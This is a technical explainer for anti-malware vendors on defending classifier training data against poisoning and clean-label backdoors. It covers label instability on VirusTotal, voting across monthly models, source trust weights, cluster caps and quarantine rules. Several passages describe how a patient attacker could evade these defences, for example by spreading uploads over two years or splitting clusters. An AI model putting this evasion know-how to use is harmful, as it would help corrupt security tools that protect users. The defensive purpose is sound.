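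Finding the clusters takes a lot of computation, because a million new files a day, as in VirusTotal's feed, make roughly 500 billion pairs to compare. Van Liebergen and colleagues tested three clustering methods, and only the simplest could keep up, sorting 235 million files in 15 hours. It groups files that have exactly the same value for one feature, such as a structural hash that VirusTotal calculates from a program's imports, sections and other properties. On test data with known families, grouping by well-chosen features gave clusters that were 90% to 99% pure, though it could split one family into several clusters. A mutation tool that changes a program's structure could split a burst in the same way, so the vendor should also run a slower similarity search on families that are growing unusually fast.

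The clusters also help label files. The researchers found 29,000 clusters in which most files were detected as malware. These clusters also contained 190,000 files that no engine detected, which were probably malware.

### Labels too young to trust

A label also has an age, the time between the file's first submission and the scan that produced the label, so it doesn't grow while the file sits in storage. If somebody uploads a file in January and nobody scans it again, in June the file is five months old but its label still reflects what the engines could detect in January.

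The most detailed measurements of how labels change come from Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They took 14,423 Windows programs first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018, about half of which had at least one detection. They had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 396 days and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines.

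The engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times. More than two thirds were glitches in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back at the next scan. About two thirds of all changes came with an engine update, but in 15% an engine gave different verdicts on consecutive days even though its version and update date were the same.

Waiting did little to stabilize individual engines' verdicts. On the first day, only 9.4% of files had a full set of verdicts that would not change during the study, and the share was the same on day 50. The combined label was much more stable if the threshold was well chosen. When one detection was enough to call a file malware, 41.6% of files changed label at least once during the year. With a threshold of two, only 3.1% did, and the share stayed below 10% for every threshold up to 31. It rose to 30.2% at a threshold of 40, because the number of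 engines that detect well-known malware fluctuates around that level.

The instability of a low threshold matters because requiring goodware to have no detections is the same as using a threshold of one. Among the files with no detections on the first day, 81% got at least one during the study. A vendor that required a clean result in every scan would lose most of these files. Joyce and colleagues used only the latest scan and discarded unclear files. Under that rule, a glitch makes the vendor lose a goodware sample but doesn't create a wrong label. Scanning a file on three consecutive days identifies most glitches. When Zhu and colleagues removed them, the share of files with both labels at a threshold of one fell from 41.6% to 14.3%.

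When a sample was first seen recently, a benign label is less trustworthy than a malicious one. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites Kantchelian and colleagues, who observed that vendors change their verdicts to correct errors, especially missed malware. The 30-day wait that Joyce and colleagues required for benign files allows time for such corrections.

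Zhu and colleagues point out that a stable label can still be wrong. Waiting also gives engines time to copy a mistake, as they did with Panda's harmless test program, and it doesn't protect against a clean-label backdoor.

### Letting models from different months vote

Besides helping to pick out suspicious files, the dates can limit the damage from files that nobody suspects. Most research on poisoning defences assumes that the attacker can plant only a limited number of samples, but someone who can upload files for free can always upload more. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead assumes a limit on the attacker's time.

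They give each sample a birth date, the time when it became available for collection, and measure an attack in two ways. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack started, and duration is how long it lasted:

- earliness = end of collection − first planted sample + 1
- duration = last planted sample − first planted sample + 1

If a vendor collects data by month through December, and an attacker plants files from September through November, the earliness is 12 − 9 + 1 = 4 months and the duration is 11 − 9 + 1 = 3 months. Neither figure depends on the number of planted files.

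Their defence, temporal aggregation, works as follows:

1. Each month, the vendor trains one new model, using only samples from the last *n* months.
2. It keeps the latest *k* models.
3. To classify a file, it takes a vote among these *k* models, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

#### A voting example

Take *n* = 1 and *k* = 7, so that seven models vote and each has seen a single month of data. They vote on one file in December:

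| Model trained on | June | July | August | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Malware | Malware | Malware | Malware | Malware | Malware | Benign |

The result is malware by six votes to one. An attack that began in October could have affected only the last three models. Even if it turned all three, the result would still be malware by four votes to three. An attack that began in September could have affected four models, enough to change the result. For this file, the verdict is therefore safe against any attack with an earliness of up to three months, even if the attacker planted a million samples.

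The answer is different for duration because the attack could have come at any time. An attack lasting three months might have affected the models for June, July and August. With December's benign vote, that would make four votes for benign and three for malware. An attack lasting two months could have produced at most three benign votes, so the verdict is safe against attacks lasting up to two months.

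The choice of *n* affects how long an attack must last. With *n* = 3, every sample goes into three consecutive models, so even a one-month attack could affect three models and change this verdict. The attack must still start three months early, because one that starts in October can't affect a model trained in September. Similarly, if a vendor retrains on its whole archive, one early planted file affects every model trained after it. Keeping old models and letting them vote can still give the vendor some protection against recent attacks.

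#### What the experiments measured

Wang and Feizi tested the method on news headlines, not malware. They used 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017 and trained a new model for each month to sort them into 41 categories. They tested on 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months and tried 20 combinations of *n* and *k*.

With *n* = 1 and *k* = 24, a sizeable share of the predictions were provably safe against attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was slightly lower than that of the best single model, which classified 54.09% of the headlines correctly. Raising *k* improved both kinds of protection but slightly lowered accuracy, while raising *n* sharply reduced the protection against long attacks. The researchers counted the votes on clean data and calculated which predictions no attack within the limits could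 have changed, as in the example above, without running any attacks.

Training takes little extra compute, since the vendor trains one new model a month anyway, but the vendor has to run *k* models on every file. The headline models shared one large component that needed to run only once per headline, which reduced the compute needed to run them all. A malware vendor could similarly extract a file's features once and pass them to all its models.

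The bigger problem for a malware vendor is that old models weren't trained on new malware. Even among the headlines, old data lost its value at different rates. When Wang and Feizi trained on the latest 12 months instead of one, accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, while accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. In the seven-model example, a malware family that first appeared in November might get only two votes and pass as benign. The vote discards what only the newest models have learned, whether from an attacker or from a real outbreak.

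A vendor could avoid much of this loss by flagging a file if either the newest model or the vote classifies it as malware. The newest model would still catch the November family, and an attacker who planted a backdoor in October would still have to get past the older models. This rule would raise more false alarms, and it wouldn't stop an attack that makes harmless software look malicious. Nobody appears to have tested the rule on malware.

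#### Which timestamps the method can use

The argument depends on the assumption that attackers can't directly set a sample's birth date. They can choose when to insert a sample, and can delay a clean one by blocking its original upload and submitting it later, but nothing they plant can have a birth date from before the attack began.

Compile times violate this assumption because an attacker can forge them. If a vendor sorted its samples by compile time, an attacker could upload files in one afternoon with dates spread over seven months. When the vendor next rebuilt its monthly models, the training data for each of those months would include planted files.

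The vendor's own arrival log satisfies the assumption, as long as nobody can rewrite old entries. Wang and Feizi suggest using the time when a sample was first seen. The aggregator's first submission date is also suitable if the vendor trusts the aggregator's records. A partner's date is riskier because a corrupt or careless partner could put planted files into any month. If a vendor buys a partner's archive in December, it should file every sample under December, even if the partner dates some of them to 2023.

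Labels need a date too, because an attacker may corrupt the label instead of the file. Suppose a harmless program arrives in January, and in November an attacker gets several engines to flag it. If the vendor updates the label and rebuilds January's model, the November attack affects that model. The safe rule is to date each sample by its file or its label, whichever came later. This conflicts with the advice to wait for mature labels, since a January file with an April label then belongs to April. The vendor has to train on somewhat older files, but an attack still can't affect models dated before it.

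### Patient attackers and new software

An attacker who starts early enough can get past all of these checks. Spread over 24 months, the 6,000 files of a clean-label backdoor come to 250 a month, or about eight a day, in a feed that receives a million new files a day. The first-seen dates are all genuine, the files don't arrive in a burst, and their labels are correct no matter how old the files are.

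Voting among 24 monthly models doesn't help much either. Each model trains on about a twenty-fourth of the data and receives a twenty-fourth of the planted files, so the poisoning ratio is the same as for a single model trained on everything. An attack this long is also beyond the limits on earliness and duration within which 24 models can guarantee robustness.

But a slow attack is risky for the attacker, who has to choose the pattern two years in advance and hope that the vendor doesn't change its features. The longer the campaign lasts, the more chances the vendor has to notice one of the accounts and trace the rest. It is still unknown how well a slow attack works against a real malware pipeline. Dolejš and colleagues tested only a single round of poisoning and left repeated rounds to future work.

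The other difficulty is that legitimate new software has the same history as a planted file. When a small company releases an accounting tool, the program has no history and no signature reputation, and it may exist in a dozen near-identical builds. In the year that van Liebergen and colleagues studied, 89% of the files in VirusTotal's feed were new to the service.

Rarity doesn't separate planted files from genuine ones either. If a vendor collects 100,000 genuine benign files from telemetry in a month, about 94,000 of them will be on only one device, based on the earlier figure of 94%. If an attacker plants 250 files, each on one device, a rarity check flags about 94,250 files, and only one in 377 of those is planted.

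## Turning trust in a source into training weights

A vendor can keep rare or doubtful files in the training set and give each one less weight, rather than discarding them all.

### The weighted loss

A learning algorithm fits a model by making its loss small. The loss on one sample measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ordinary training minimises the average loss over all samples. In weighted training, each sample also has a trust weight, set according to its source, and the algorithm minimises the weighted average:

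weighted loss = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on sample i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a telemetry file has weight 1 and an uploaded file has weight 0.1. If the model can't classify both correctly, the algorithm will favor the telemetry file unless the loss from getting the uploaded file wrong is more than ten times as large. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling all of them changes nothing. Common training software accepts a weight for each sample, so the vendor can keep its existing learning algorithm.

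### Setting the weights by hand

The simplest method is to assign a number to each rank. The ranking gives only an order, so the numbers are a judgement. Suppose a vendor has a million samples and chooses these weights:

| Source | Samples | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 50% |
| Partner feeds | 300,000 | 0.5 | 150,000 | 37.5% |
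| Public uploads | 500,000 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 12.5% |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 400,000 | 100% |

An attacker has planted 600 of the public uploads. Without weights, they make up 0.06% of the training set. With weights, they count as 60 files out of 400,000, or 0.015%. Each planted file's weight falls by nine tenths, but the attacker's share falls only fourfold because most of the other files are also given less weight.

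The dose table from Yang and colleagues gives a rough idea of what these weights achieve. With labels from 13 engines, their attack succeeded 92.08% of the time when the files planted for each target made up 0.06% of the training set, and 82.08% of the time at 0.015%. So the weights would lower the attacker's success rate by about ten percentage points, and the attacker could undo this by uploading 2,400 files instead of 600, which is a small obstacle on a site where uploads are free.

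#### What the weights cost in data

Down-weighting also wastes some of the honest data. The effective sample size measures how much is left. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average as precise as the weighted one:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average of independent measurements, which is proportional to Σw²/(Σw)². With equal weights, this ratio is 1/n. In the example, Σw is 400,000 and Σw² is 200,000 + 75,000 + 5,000 = 280,000, so the effective sample size is about 571,000. Random error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the error here is about 32% larger than with a million equally weighted samples.

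The next table keeps the other two weights fixed and varies the weight of public uploads.

| Weight of a public upload | Effective sample size | Attacker's share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900,000 | 0.050% |
| 0.25 | 737,000 | 0.032% |
| 0.1 | 571,000 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 509,000 | 0.008% |
| 0 | 445,000 | 0% |

A weight of 0.5 barely affects the attacker. Giving the public uploads a weight of 0.1 still adds the equivalent of about 126,000 samples. But the formula doesn't account for what the files contain. The uploads are worth more than this if they include the only examples of some malware family, and less if half of them are variants of a few worms.

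### Why a lower weight differs from fewer files

Yang and colleagues varied the number of planted files, not their weight, so the comparison with their table is only approximate.

An attack on one program depends mostly on the training files that resemble that program. Suppose the vendor has 20 genuine versions of the program from customers' machines, each with weight 1. Without weights, the attacker's 600 variants outnumber them 30 to 1. At a weight of 0.1 each, the variants count as 60, and the ratio falls to 3 to 1. But if the 20 genuine versions are public uploads too, they count as 2, and the ratio is 30 to 1 again. Source weights therefore protect a program well if the vendor also has it from a more trusted source, and hardly at all otherwise.

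Weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The networks favoured the heavier class early in training, but after many more passes through the data, the results for most weight ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

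This happens because a large network can learn to classify every training sample correctly, so it doesn't have to get one wrong to get another right. The theory is clearest for a linear model when a straight boundary can separate the two classes. With enough training, the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest samples on either side, and its position depends on where those samples are, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect. A planted file with weight 0.1 may end up influencing such a model about as much as one with weight 1.

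Byrd and Lipton recovered part of the weights' effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, but not with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same difference. This remedy is awkward because it ties the strength of the trust weights to a setting that vendors normally choose for other reasons. These experiments used neural networks and linear models. An ensemble of decision trees with a limited number of branches can't fit every file, so weights should affect it more, but a vendor should check this by training with and without the weights.

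A vendor can avoid the problem by keeping each file with a probability equal to its weight, so that it keeps every telemetry file, half of the partner files and a tenth of the public uploads. This leaves about 400,000 files, of which about 60 are planted. The planted files that were dropped cannot affect the model, however long it trains. The drawback is a smaller effective sample size, 400,000 instead of 571,000.

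### Weights from audited error rates

A vendor can estimate the weights by having analysts check a random selection of files from each source and count the wrong labels. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, a reasonable weight is 1 − 2*e*. For example, if 10 of 100 labels are wrong, they roughly cancel out 10 right ones, which leaves 80 files' worth of evidence and a weight of 0.8. At an error rate of 50%, the labels are no better than coin tosses and the weight is 0.

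If analysts check *n* files from a source and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is 1% for 300 files and 10% for 30. A cautious vendor uses this upper limit, so a source with 300 checked files gets a weight of 0.98 and one with 30 gets 0.8.

Audits find common mistakes but are poor at finding attacks. The 600 planted files are 0.12% of the public uploads, so a random selection of 1,000 uploads has a 30% chance of containing none of them. If the analysts find one and notice that its label is wrong, the measured error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points and the weight falls by 0.002. A clean-label backdoor doesn't affect the error rate, because its files are labeled correctly.

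An error rate measures how often a source is wrong by accident, while the ranking reflects how easily somebody could corrupt it. A vendor can convert each into a weight and multiply the two. A public upload with a rank weight of 0.1, from a site with an audited weight of 0.8, would get a training weight of 0.08.

### Weights from a comparison with trusted data

A vendor can calculate the weights from data if it has a reference set, which is a small set of samples whose origin and labels it has verified itself. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) gives a low weight to sources whose data look different from the reference set.

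Each source *i*, which has mᵢ samples, gets a share αᵢ of the total weight. The shares add up to 1, and each sample in source *i* gets a weight of αᵢ/mᵢ. In the example above, the shares are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125.

The method also uses a discrepancy, dᵢ, to measure how much a source differs from the reference set. It is the largest gap, across all models of the chosen type, between a model's error rates on the two sets. If some model is wrong on 4% of the reference set and 15% of the source, and no other model has a wider gap, the discrepancy is 0.11.

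#### Deriving the rule

The vendor wants a model that makes few errors on files like those in the reference set, but trains it on the weighted sources. The result can go wrong in two ways.

For any model, the error rate measured on samples from source *i* may be wrong by up to dᵢ. If source *i* has a share αᵢ of the total weight, the weighted error rate is wrong by at most Σαᵢdᵢ.

The samples may also be unrepresentative by chance. Replacing one file in source *i* changes the weighted error rate by at most αᵢ/mᵢ. Summing the square of this bound over the source's mᵢ files gives αᵢ²/mᵢ. By a standard probability inequality, the chance error is then, with high probability, at most a constant times √(Σαᵢ²/mᵢ), summed over all sources.

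Both kinds of error can flatter the trained model and make the best possible model look worse, so each counts twice. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, with high probability, the trained model's error rate exceeds that of the best model by at most

2Σαᵢdᵢ + a constant × √(Σαᵢ²/mᵢ) + a term for the complexity of the model type.

They expect the complexity term to depend little on the weights, so they drop it and combine the constants into one number, λ. The rule is to choose the shares that minimise

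Σαᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σαᵢ²/mᵢ).

The square root equals 1 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so the rule balances using sources that resemble the reference set against keeping the effective sample size large.

#### What λ does

In the solution, each sample's weight is proportional to μ − dᵢ, where μ is a cut-off that depends on λ. Any source whose discrepancy exceeds the cut-off gets no weight. For example, suppose the discrepancies are 0.02 for telemetry, 0.07 for partner feeds and 0.11 for public uploads. If λ is about 53, the cut-off is 0.12 and the differences μ − dᵢ are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. These are in the same ratio as the weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 that the vendor chose by hand.

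If λ is very large, the cut-off is so high that differences between sources hardly matter, and every sample gets the same weight, as if the vendor had merged all its data. As λ approaches zero, the cut-off falls until only the source with the smallest discrepancy has any weight. If the reference set is itself one of the sources, its discrepancy is zero, and the vendor trains on the reference set alone. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation. They repeatedly set aside part of the reference set and pick the value that gives the fewest errors on the parts set aside.

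To calculate a discrepancy, they reverse all the labels in the source, mix its files with the reference set and train a model on the mixture. A model that fits both parts is right about the reference set and wrong about the source's original labels, which means the source and the reference set disagree strongly. This works only with a fairly simple model, and they used linear ones. A model large enough to memorise any labels would give a discrepancy close to 1 for almost every source.

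#### What the experiments found

One experiment used customer reviews of 957 Amazon products. The task was to tell positive from negative reviews of one product, given 100 trusted reviews of it and 100 reviews of each of the other products. The method misclassified 28.9% of the test reviews, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the reviews merged together. The gains are small but much larger than the statistical uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points.

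The other main experiment tested the method on deliberately damaged data. The researchers divided animal photographs into 60 groups of 500 and used one group as the reference set. They then damaged some of the other 59 in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. Testing each kind of damage on 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black, gave 510 comparisons for each number of damaged groups. The table shows how often the method clearly beat merging all the data.

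| Share of each damaged group altered | 10 groups damaged | 30 groups damaged | 50 groups damaged | 55 groups damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 115 | 370 | 468 | 479 |
| Half | 0 | 158 | 241 | 223 |
| One fifth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The method was never clearly worse than merging. When the researchers had altered every image in the damaged groups, it worked even with most of the groups damaged. But with only a fifth of each group altered, it beat merging in at most 2 of 510 comparisons. This may be partly because random damage on this scale does little harm, which left little room for improvement.

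#### Small attacks in large sources

The result for lightly damaged groups is bad news for an anti-malware vendor, because an attacker would plant far less than a fifth of a source. Such a small attack can barely change the discrepancy. If an attacker replaces a share ρ of a source's files, neither the discrepancy nor any model's error rate on that source can change by more than ρ. For 600 files among 500,000 public uploads, the limit is 0.0012. In the example, a change of that size would lower the weight of a public upload from 0.1 to no less than about 0.09.

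Even that much is hard to measure, because with a reference set of 10,000 files, chance alone typically shifts an error rate of 5% by about 0.2 percentage points. Cross-validation doesn't help, because it measures the average error rate, which a targeted attack hardly changes. The method is better suited to finding a feed that has become unreliable as a whole.

#### Honest sources that look unusual

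The method can also give a source little weight just because its data is different. In a smaller version of the review experiment, the model classified reviews of one book, and the ten other sources were reviews of either other books or unrelated products such as USB drives. As the researchers replaced books with unrelated products, the method's results approached those of training on the trusted reviews alone. It had largely stopped using the unrelated products' reviews, although they were genuine and nobody had tampered with them.

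Weighting sources by their discrepancy from a reference set was sensible for book reviews, but it can underweight useful goodware. Suppose a vendor built its reference set from popular programs, and a partner supplies correctly labelled in-house software from hospitals. The hospital software will have a high discrepancy and get little weight, although it is the kind of goodware the vendor most needs. To prevent this, the vendor has to verify some hospital software itself and add it to the reference set, and do the same for every other kind of file it cares about.

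#### Stronger attackers and other methods

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) points out that the earlier method needs trusted data and assumes a fairly weak attacker, who can change the kind of data a source produces but can't choose individual samples. The paper studies an attacker who can rewrite whole sources at will. If fewer than half the sources are corrupt, a suitable algorithm can get as close as desired to the best model, given enough samples from each source. But no such guarantee is possible if the vendor merges all the sources before applying a robust training method. This is a theoretical argument for keeping each file's source on record during training.

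The guarantee assumes that all honest sources draw from the same population, but telemetry and public uploads draw from very different ones. It also fails if the attacker gets a few files into most of the sources. If a vendor treats every upload account as a separate source, an attacker can open enough accounts to hold a majority. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that adding sources may not help if each supplies only a few samples.

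*A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) describes another approach, developed for satellite images. It adds source information to each label, then uses that information and a small clean set to weight each source during training. The method was designed for inaccurate or outdated labels, so it provides no evidence about how well this approach works against attackers.

### Capping groups of similar files

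An attacker can make up for a low source weight by uploading more files. To prevent this, the vendor caps the total weight of each cluster of near-duplicate files. If their combined weight exceeds the cap, the vendor scales down the weight of every file in the cluster.

Suppose the attacker's 600 variants form one cluster. At 0.1 each, their total weight is 60. Capping the cluster's weight at 5 reduces each variant's weight to about 0.008 and the cluster's share of the total to about 0.001%. That share would be the same if the attacker uploaded 60,000 variants.

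In the dose table, attacks with five planted files per target still succeeded 56.25% of the time. Those files made up 0.004% of that training set, so the capped cluster has an even smaller share and may do less harm. But if the number of variants around the target matters more than their share, the attack would still succeed more than half the time.

Caps also affect files uploaded in good faith. A worm with 50,000 variants would count as five files, which does little harm if the variants are nearly identical. The cap does more harm if the clustering groups thousands of unrelated programs because their developers used the same installer kit. A softer rule sets the cap at the square root of the cluster's size, so 10,000 files count as 100, but an attacker could then double a cluster's weight by uploading four times as many files.

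#### How variants escape

A cap works only if the vendor recognises the variants as a group. Every clustering method relies on some measure of similarity, and a variant can differ in what that method measures. Grouping by exact structural values has this weakness, and a similarity hash may fail if somebody compresses the program or adds a lot of unrelated data. An attacker can also make several small clusters, each below the cap.

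Yang and colleagues therefore suggest comparing files in several ways, including by similarity hashes, header data, structural features and the representations that a model has learned. Comparing learned representations is promising because this attack surrounds the target with files that look almost the same to the detector. If the vendor clusters files by the detector's own features, variants different enough to fall outside the cluster should also have less effect on the verdict on the target. Nobody appears to have tested how well the attack would work against this kind of clustering.

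A cluster with conflicting labels deserves a closer look before the vendor applies the cap. Suppose a cluster contains three copies of a program from its developer, labelled benign, and 100 uploaded variants labelled malicious. If each developer copy has a weight of 1 and each upload 0.1, the malicious label wins the vote 10 to 3. If the vendor limits the uploads' total weight in the cluster to 2, the benign label wins 3 to 2. It's safer still to keep the uploads out of training until an analyst has looked at them.

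Cluster caps do nothing against a clean-label backdoor made of different programs.

### When the source gives away the label

Source weights can also lead the model to learn where samples come from instead of whether they are malicious. If most goodware comes from one source and most malware from another, such a model can still do well in tests.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) demonstrates this with Android apps. In AndroZoo, a research collection of more than 11 million apps, about 80% of apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of apps with at least ten detections come from Chinese app markets. The researchers trained two detectors on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, then repeated the experiment with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play.

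| Detector | Malware detected, Chinese markets | Malware detected, Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin features | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| Opseqs features | 88.3% | 73.4% |

One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com, which indicates the app's source but not its behaviour. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in both cases because most of the apps were benign, so a vendor looking only at accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

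Trust weights can make this worse. Suppose the million samples in the earlier example divide as follows:

| Source | Goodware files | Malware files | Balanced weight, goodware | Balanced weight, malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | 180,000 | 20,000 | 0.56 | 5.00 |
| Partner feeds | 120,000 | 180,000 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Public uploads | 100,000 | 400,000 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With the original weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, malware makes up 60% of the files but only 37.5% of the weight, so the model will lean towards calling files benign. The vendor can correct this by multiplying all the malware weights by 5/3, which gives the two classes equal total weight. But telemetry would still supply 72% of the goodware weight and only 13% of the malware weight, so any trace of how the vendor collects telemetry would look like a sign of goodware.

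To remove this link, the vendor has to set the weights within each class so that every source has the same share of the goodware weight as of the malware weight. The last two columns of the table show weights set this way, with the original shares of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% and the same total weight for both classes.

Full balance has serious drawbacks. The 20,000 malicious files from telemetry make up half of the malware weight, and the effective sample size of the malware falls from about 326,000 to 75,000. The weight of uploaded goodware also rises from 0.1 to 0.25. If the attacker's 600 files are labelled benign, their share of the goodware weight roughly triples, from 0.024% to 0.075%. A source that supplies only one class, such as a honeypot, can't be balanced.

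A vendor will usually have to accept partial balance and set an upper limit on any single weight. It should also remove features that identify a source, such as a web address or a mark left by a collection tool. To find them, it can train a second model to predict which source a file came from, using only goodware and then only malware. If the predictions are accurate, the vendor should examine the features that the second model relies on. Some will reflect real differences between the sources' files, so the vendor shouldn't delete them all.

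### Trust in whoever supplied the label

So far, each weight has depended on who sent the file. The label usually comes from somebody else, and it can be more or less reliable than the sender. A customer's machine may report a program that only three engines detect, while an anonymous upload may have a label from the vendor's best analyst.

Detection counts give every engine the same say. Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2015), in *Better Malware Ground Truth*, estimated how reliable each engine was and weighted its verdicts accordingly. They used 279,327 programs that first appeared on VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Their method assumes that every file has a true label that nobody can see, and it works in a loop called expectation-maximisation:

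1. Guess how likely each file is to be malware, for example from its detection count.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each engine misses malware and how often it flags goodware.
3. Use the engines' estimated error rates to improve the guess for each file.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

*Maat* explains that consistent engines end up with more weight than erratic ones. To see why that helps, suppose one engine detects 90% of malware and flags 0.1% of goodware. Its detection multiplies the odds that a file is malware by 900. Another engine detects 60% of malware and flags 3% of goodware, so its detection multiplies the odds by only 20. If the engines make their mistakes independently, two detections from engines like the second multiply the odds by 400, which is less than a single detection from the first.

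The weighted verdicts predicted the labels derived from later evidence more accurately than any rule based on a fixed number of detections. Kantchelian and colleagues also tried a simpler method that learns the engines' weights from files with known labels. With only 100 labelled files, it identified 80% of malware while mislabelling 0.1% of goodware, compared with 60% for the best detection threshold at the same rate of mislabelled goodware. *Maat* notes that Kantchelian and colleagues didn't test whether the better labels produce a better detector.

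The loop gives more weight to engines that agree with the others, so an engine that copies its competitors' verdicts, as happened with Panda's harmless test program, may get a high weight. The weights also reflect how engines behave on ordinary files, so an attacker who has found a way to fool a reliable engine benefits from the high weight given to its verdicts.

A vendor can use the rule for audited sources to turn confidence in a label into a weight. If the label is 90% likely to be right, the chance of an error is 10% and the weight is 0.8. The vendor should then multiply this weight by the source's weight. An anonymous upload with a source weight of 0.1 stays at 0.1 even if its label is perfect. Averaging the two weights would raise it to 0.55, which would be a mistake because the files in a clean-label backdoor have perfect labels.

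## Holding samples back and testing a source before using it

A trust weight lets a doubtful file into training immediately, even if the vendor will know much more about it in a month. Quarantine keeps a sample out of training until it meets stated conditions for release. It affects only the training set, so the vendor can still block quarantined malware on customers' machines by its exact hash. Unlike Microsoft's broad signature in 2013, this block can't extend to harmless programs.

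### Running a quarantine

A vendor that held back every file from its weaker sources would lose most of its malware samples. Vendors should therefore quarantine a file only for a specific reason, add that reason to the file's provenance record, and take the file out of quarantine once somebody has resolved the issue.

| Reason for holding the file | What may be wrong | Evidence for release |
|---|---|---|
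| Engines disagree, the detection count is near the threshold, or the label changed abruptly | The label | Later scans, a sandbox run or an analyst's verdict |
| The file closely resembles a known program with the opposite label | The label | An analyst's comparison with the developer's original |
| Its near-duplicate cluster grew suddenly through a few submitters | The origin | Sightings on established, unrelated devices |
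| The dates in its record contradict each other | The supplier's statement | An explanation from the supplier, and a check of its other files |
| The vendor has never used the source before | The source as a whole | A test of the whole source |

The reasons in the first row come from Yang and colleagues.

Evidence about a held-back sample has to address the reason it was held back. A sighting on an established customer's machine suggests that the file is in real use, but it doesn't help confirm a benign label, because malware turns up on customers' machines too. A sandbox run that shows a program encrypting documents is strong evidence against a benign label. A run that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence for one, since some malware does nothing in a sandbox. An analyst can settle most doubts about a label but has time for only a few files.

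A settled benign label is also weak evidence that a file is safe to train on. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes an attack that adds about ten features of one malicious app to each of many harmless Android apps, so that a detector trained on them lets the malicious app through. The researchers submitted 19,632 of these modified apps to VirusTotal. For 11,847 of them, the original app still counted as benign, and 89% of these kept the benign label after being modified. Those labels were correct, because the apps were harmless except as training data.

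As an example of the whole procedure, suppose a vendor labels a file malware if at least five engines detect it and goodware if none do. On 2 March, somebody anonymously uploads a disk-cleaning utility that three engines detect, so the vendor holds it because its label is unclear. On 20 March, a customer's machine that has been registered for two years reports the same file. At the end of May, scans on three consecutive days show no detections, and in a sandbox the program only deletes temporary files. The vendor releases it as goodware and gives it the weight of a file from a single customer's device.

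The vendor could still have released the utility without the customer's report, because it had held the file over its label. But the file would have kept the low weight of an anonymous upload.

#### When time runs out

Some files reach the end of the holding period without enough evidence to clear them. If the vendor then releases them into training automatically after, say, 90 days, an attacker only has to wait, but deleting them would destroy evidence of a possible attack. It is better to keep these files in the archive but out of training, and to reopen a case when the file is seen again or its label changes.

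If quarantined files expire without a second sighting, the vendor should lower a file's weight for being rare but not quarantine it for that reason alone. Otherwise, nearly all of a company's in-house software would expire. Analysts should also check a random selection of the goodware that expires for other reasons, to find out what the detector is missing.

#### Who may override the rules

In an outbreak, the vendor may not want to hold samples for the full waiting period. If 1,400 variants of a new ransomware program arrive in one day and customers are reporting infections, the detector has to be trained on examples quickly. Somebody must be able to release the samples early, but that person shouldn't manage the partner that supplied them or have a bonus that depends on this month's detection rate. A reasonable rule requires two people to agree, one of them from outside the team that trains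 the model.

An override should cover a named cluster of files, not a whole source, and should end on a fixed date unless the same people renew it. The cap on the cluster's weight should still apply. The vendor should log who approved the release and why, and mark the files in the training manifest so it can find them later. An attacker could stage a burst of uploads to provoke an override, so the vendor should require reports from established customers before releasing files early.

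### Holding back or down-weighting

Quarantining a sample makes sense when waiting is likely to resolve the doubt about it. A label based on three detections will probably become clearer, and a file from a real outbreak will probably appear on customers' machines. Waiting won't make an upload site harder to corrupt, so when the doubt is about a source in general, it is better to give its samples a low weight.

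Whether to hold samples back also depends on how many there are. A vendor loses little by holding back a cluster of 600 suspicious variants, even if they turn out to be genuine, but it can't hold back half of its malware. Holding samples back is safer than giving them a low weight when the model is a neural network, which may largely ignore sample weights after long training, or when attackers can make up for a low weight by uploading more files.

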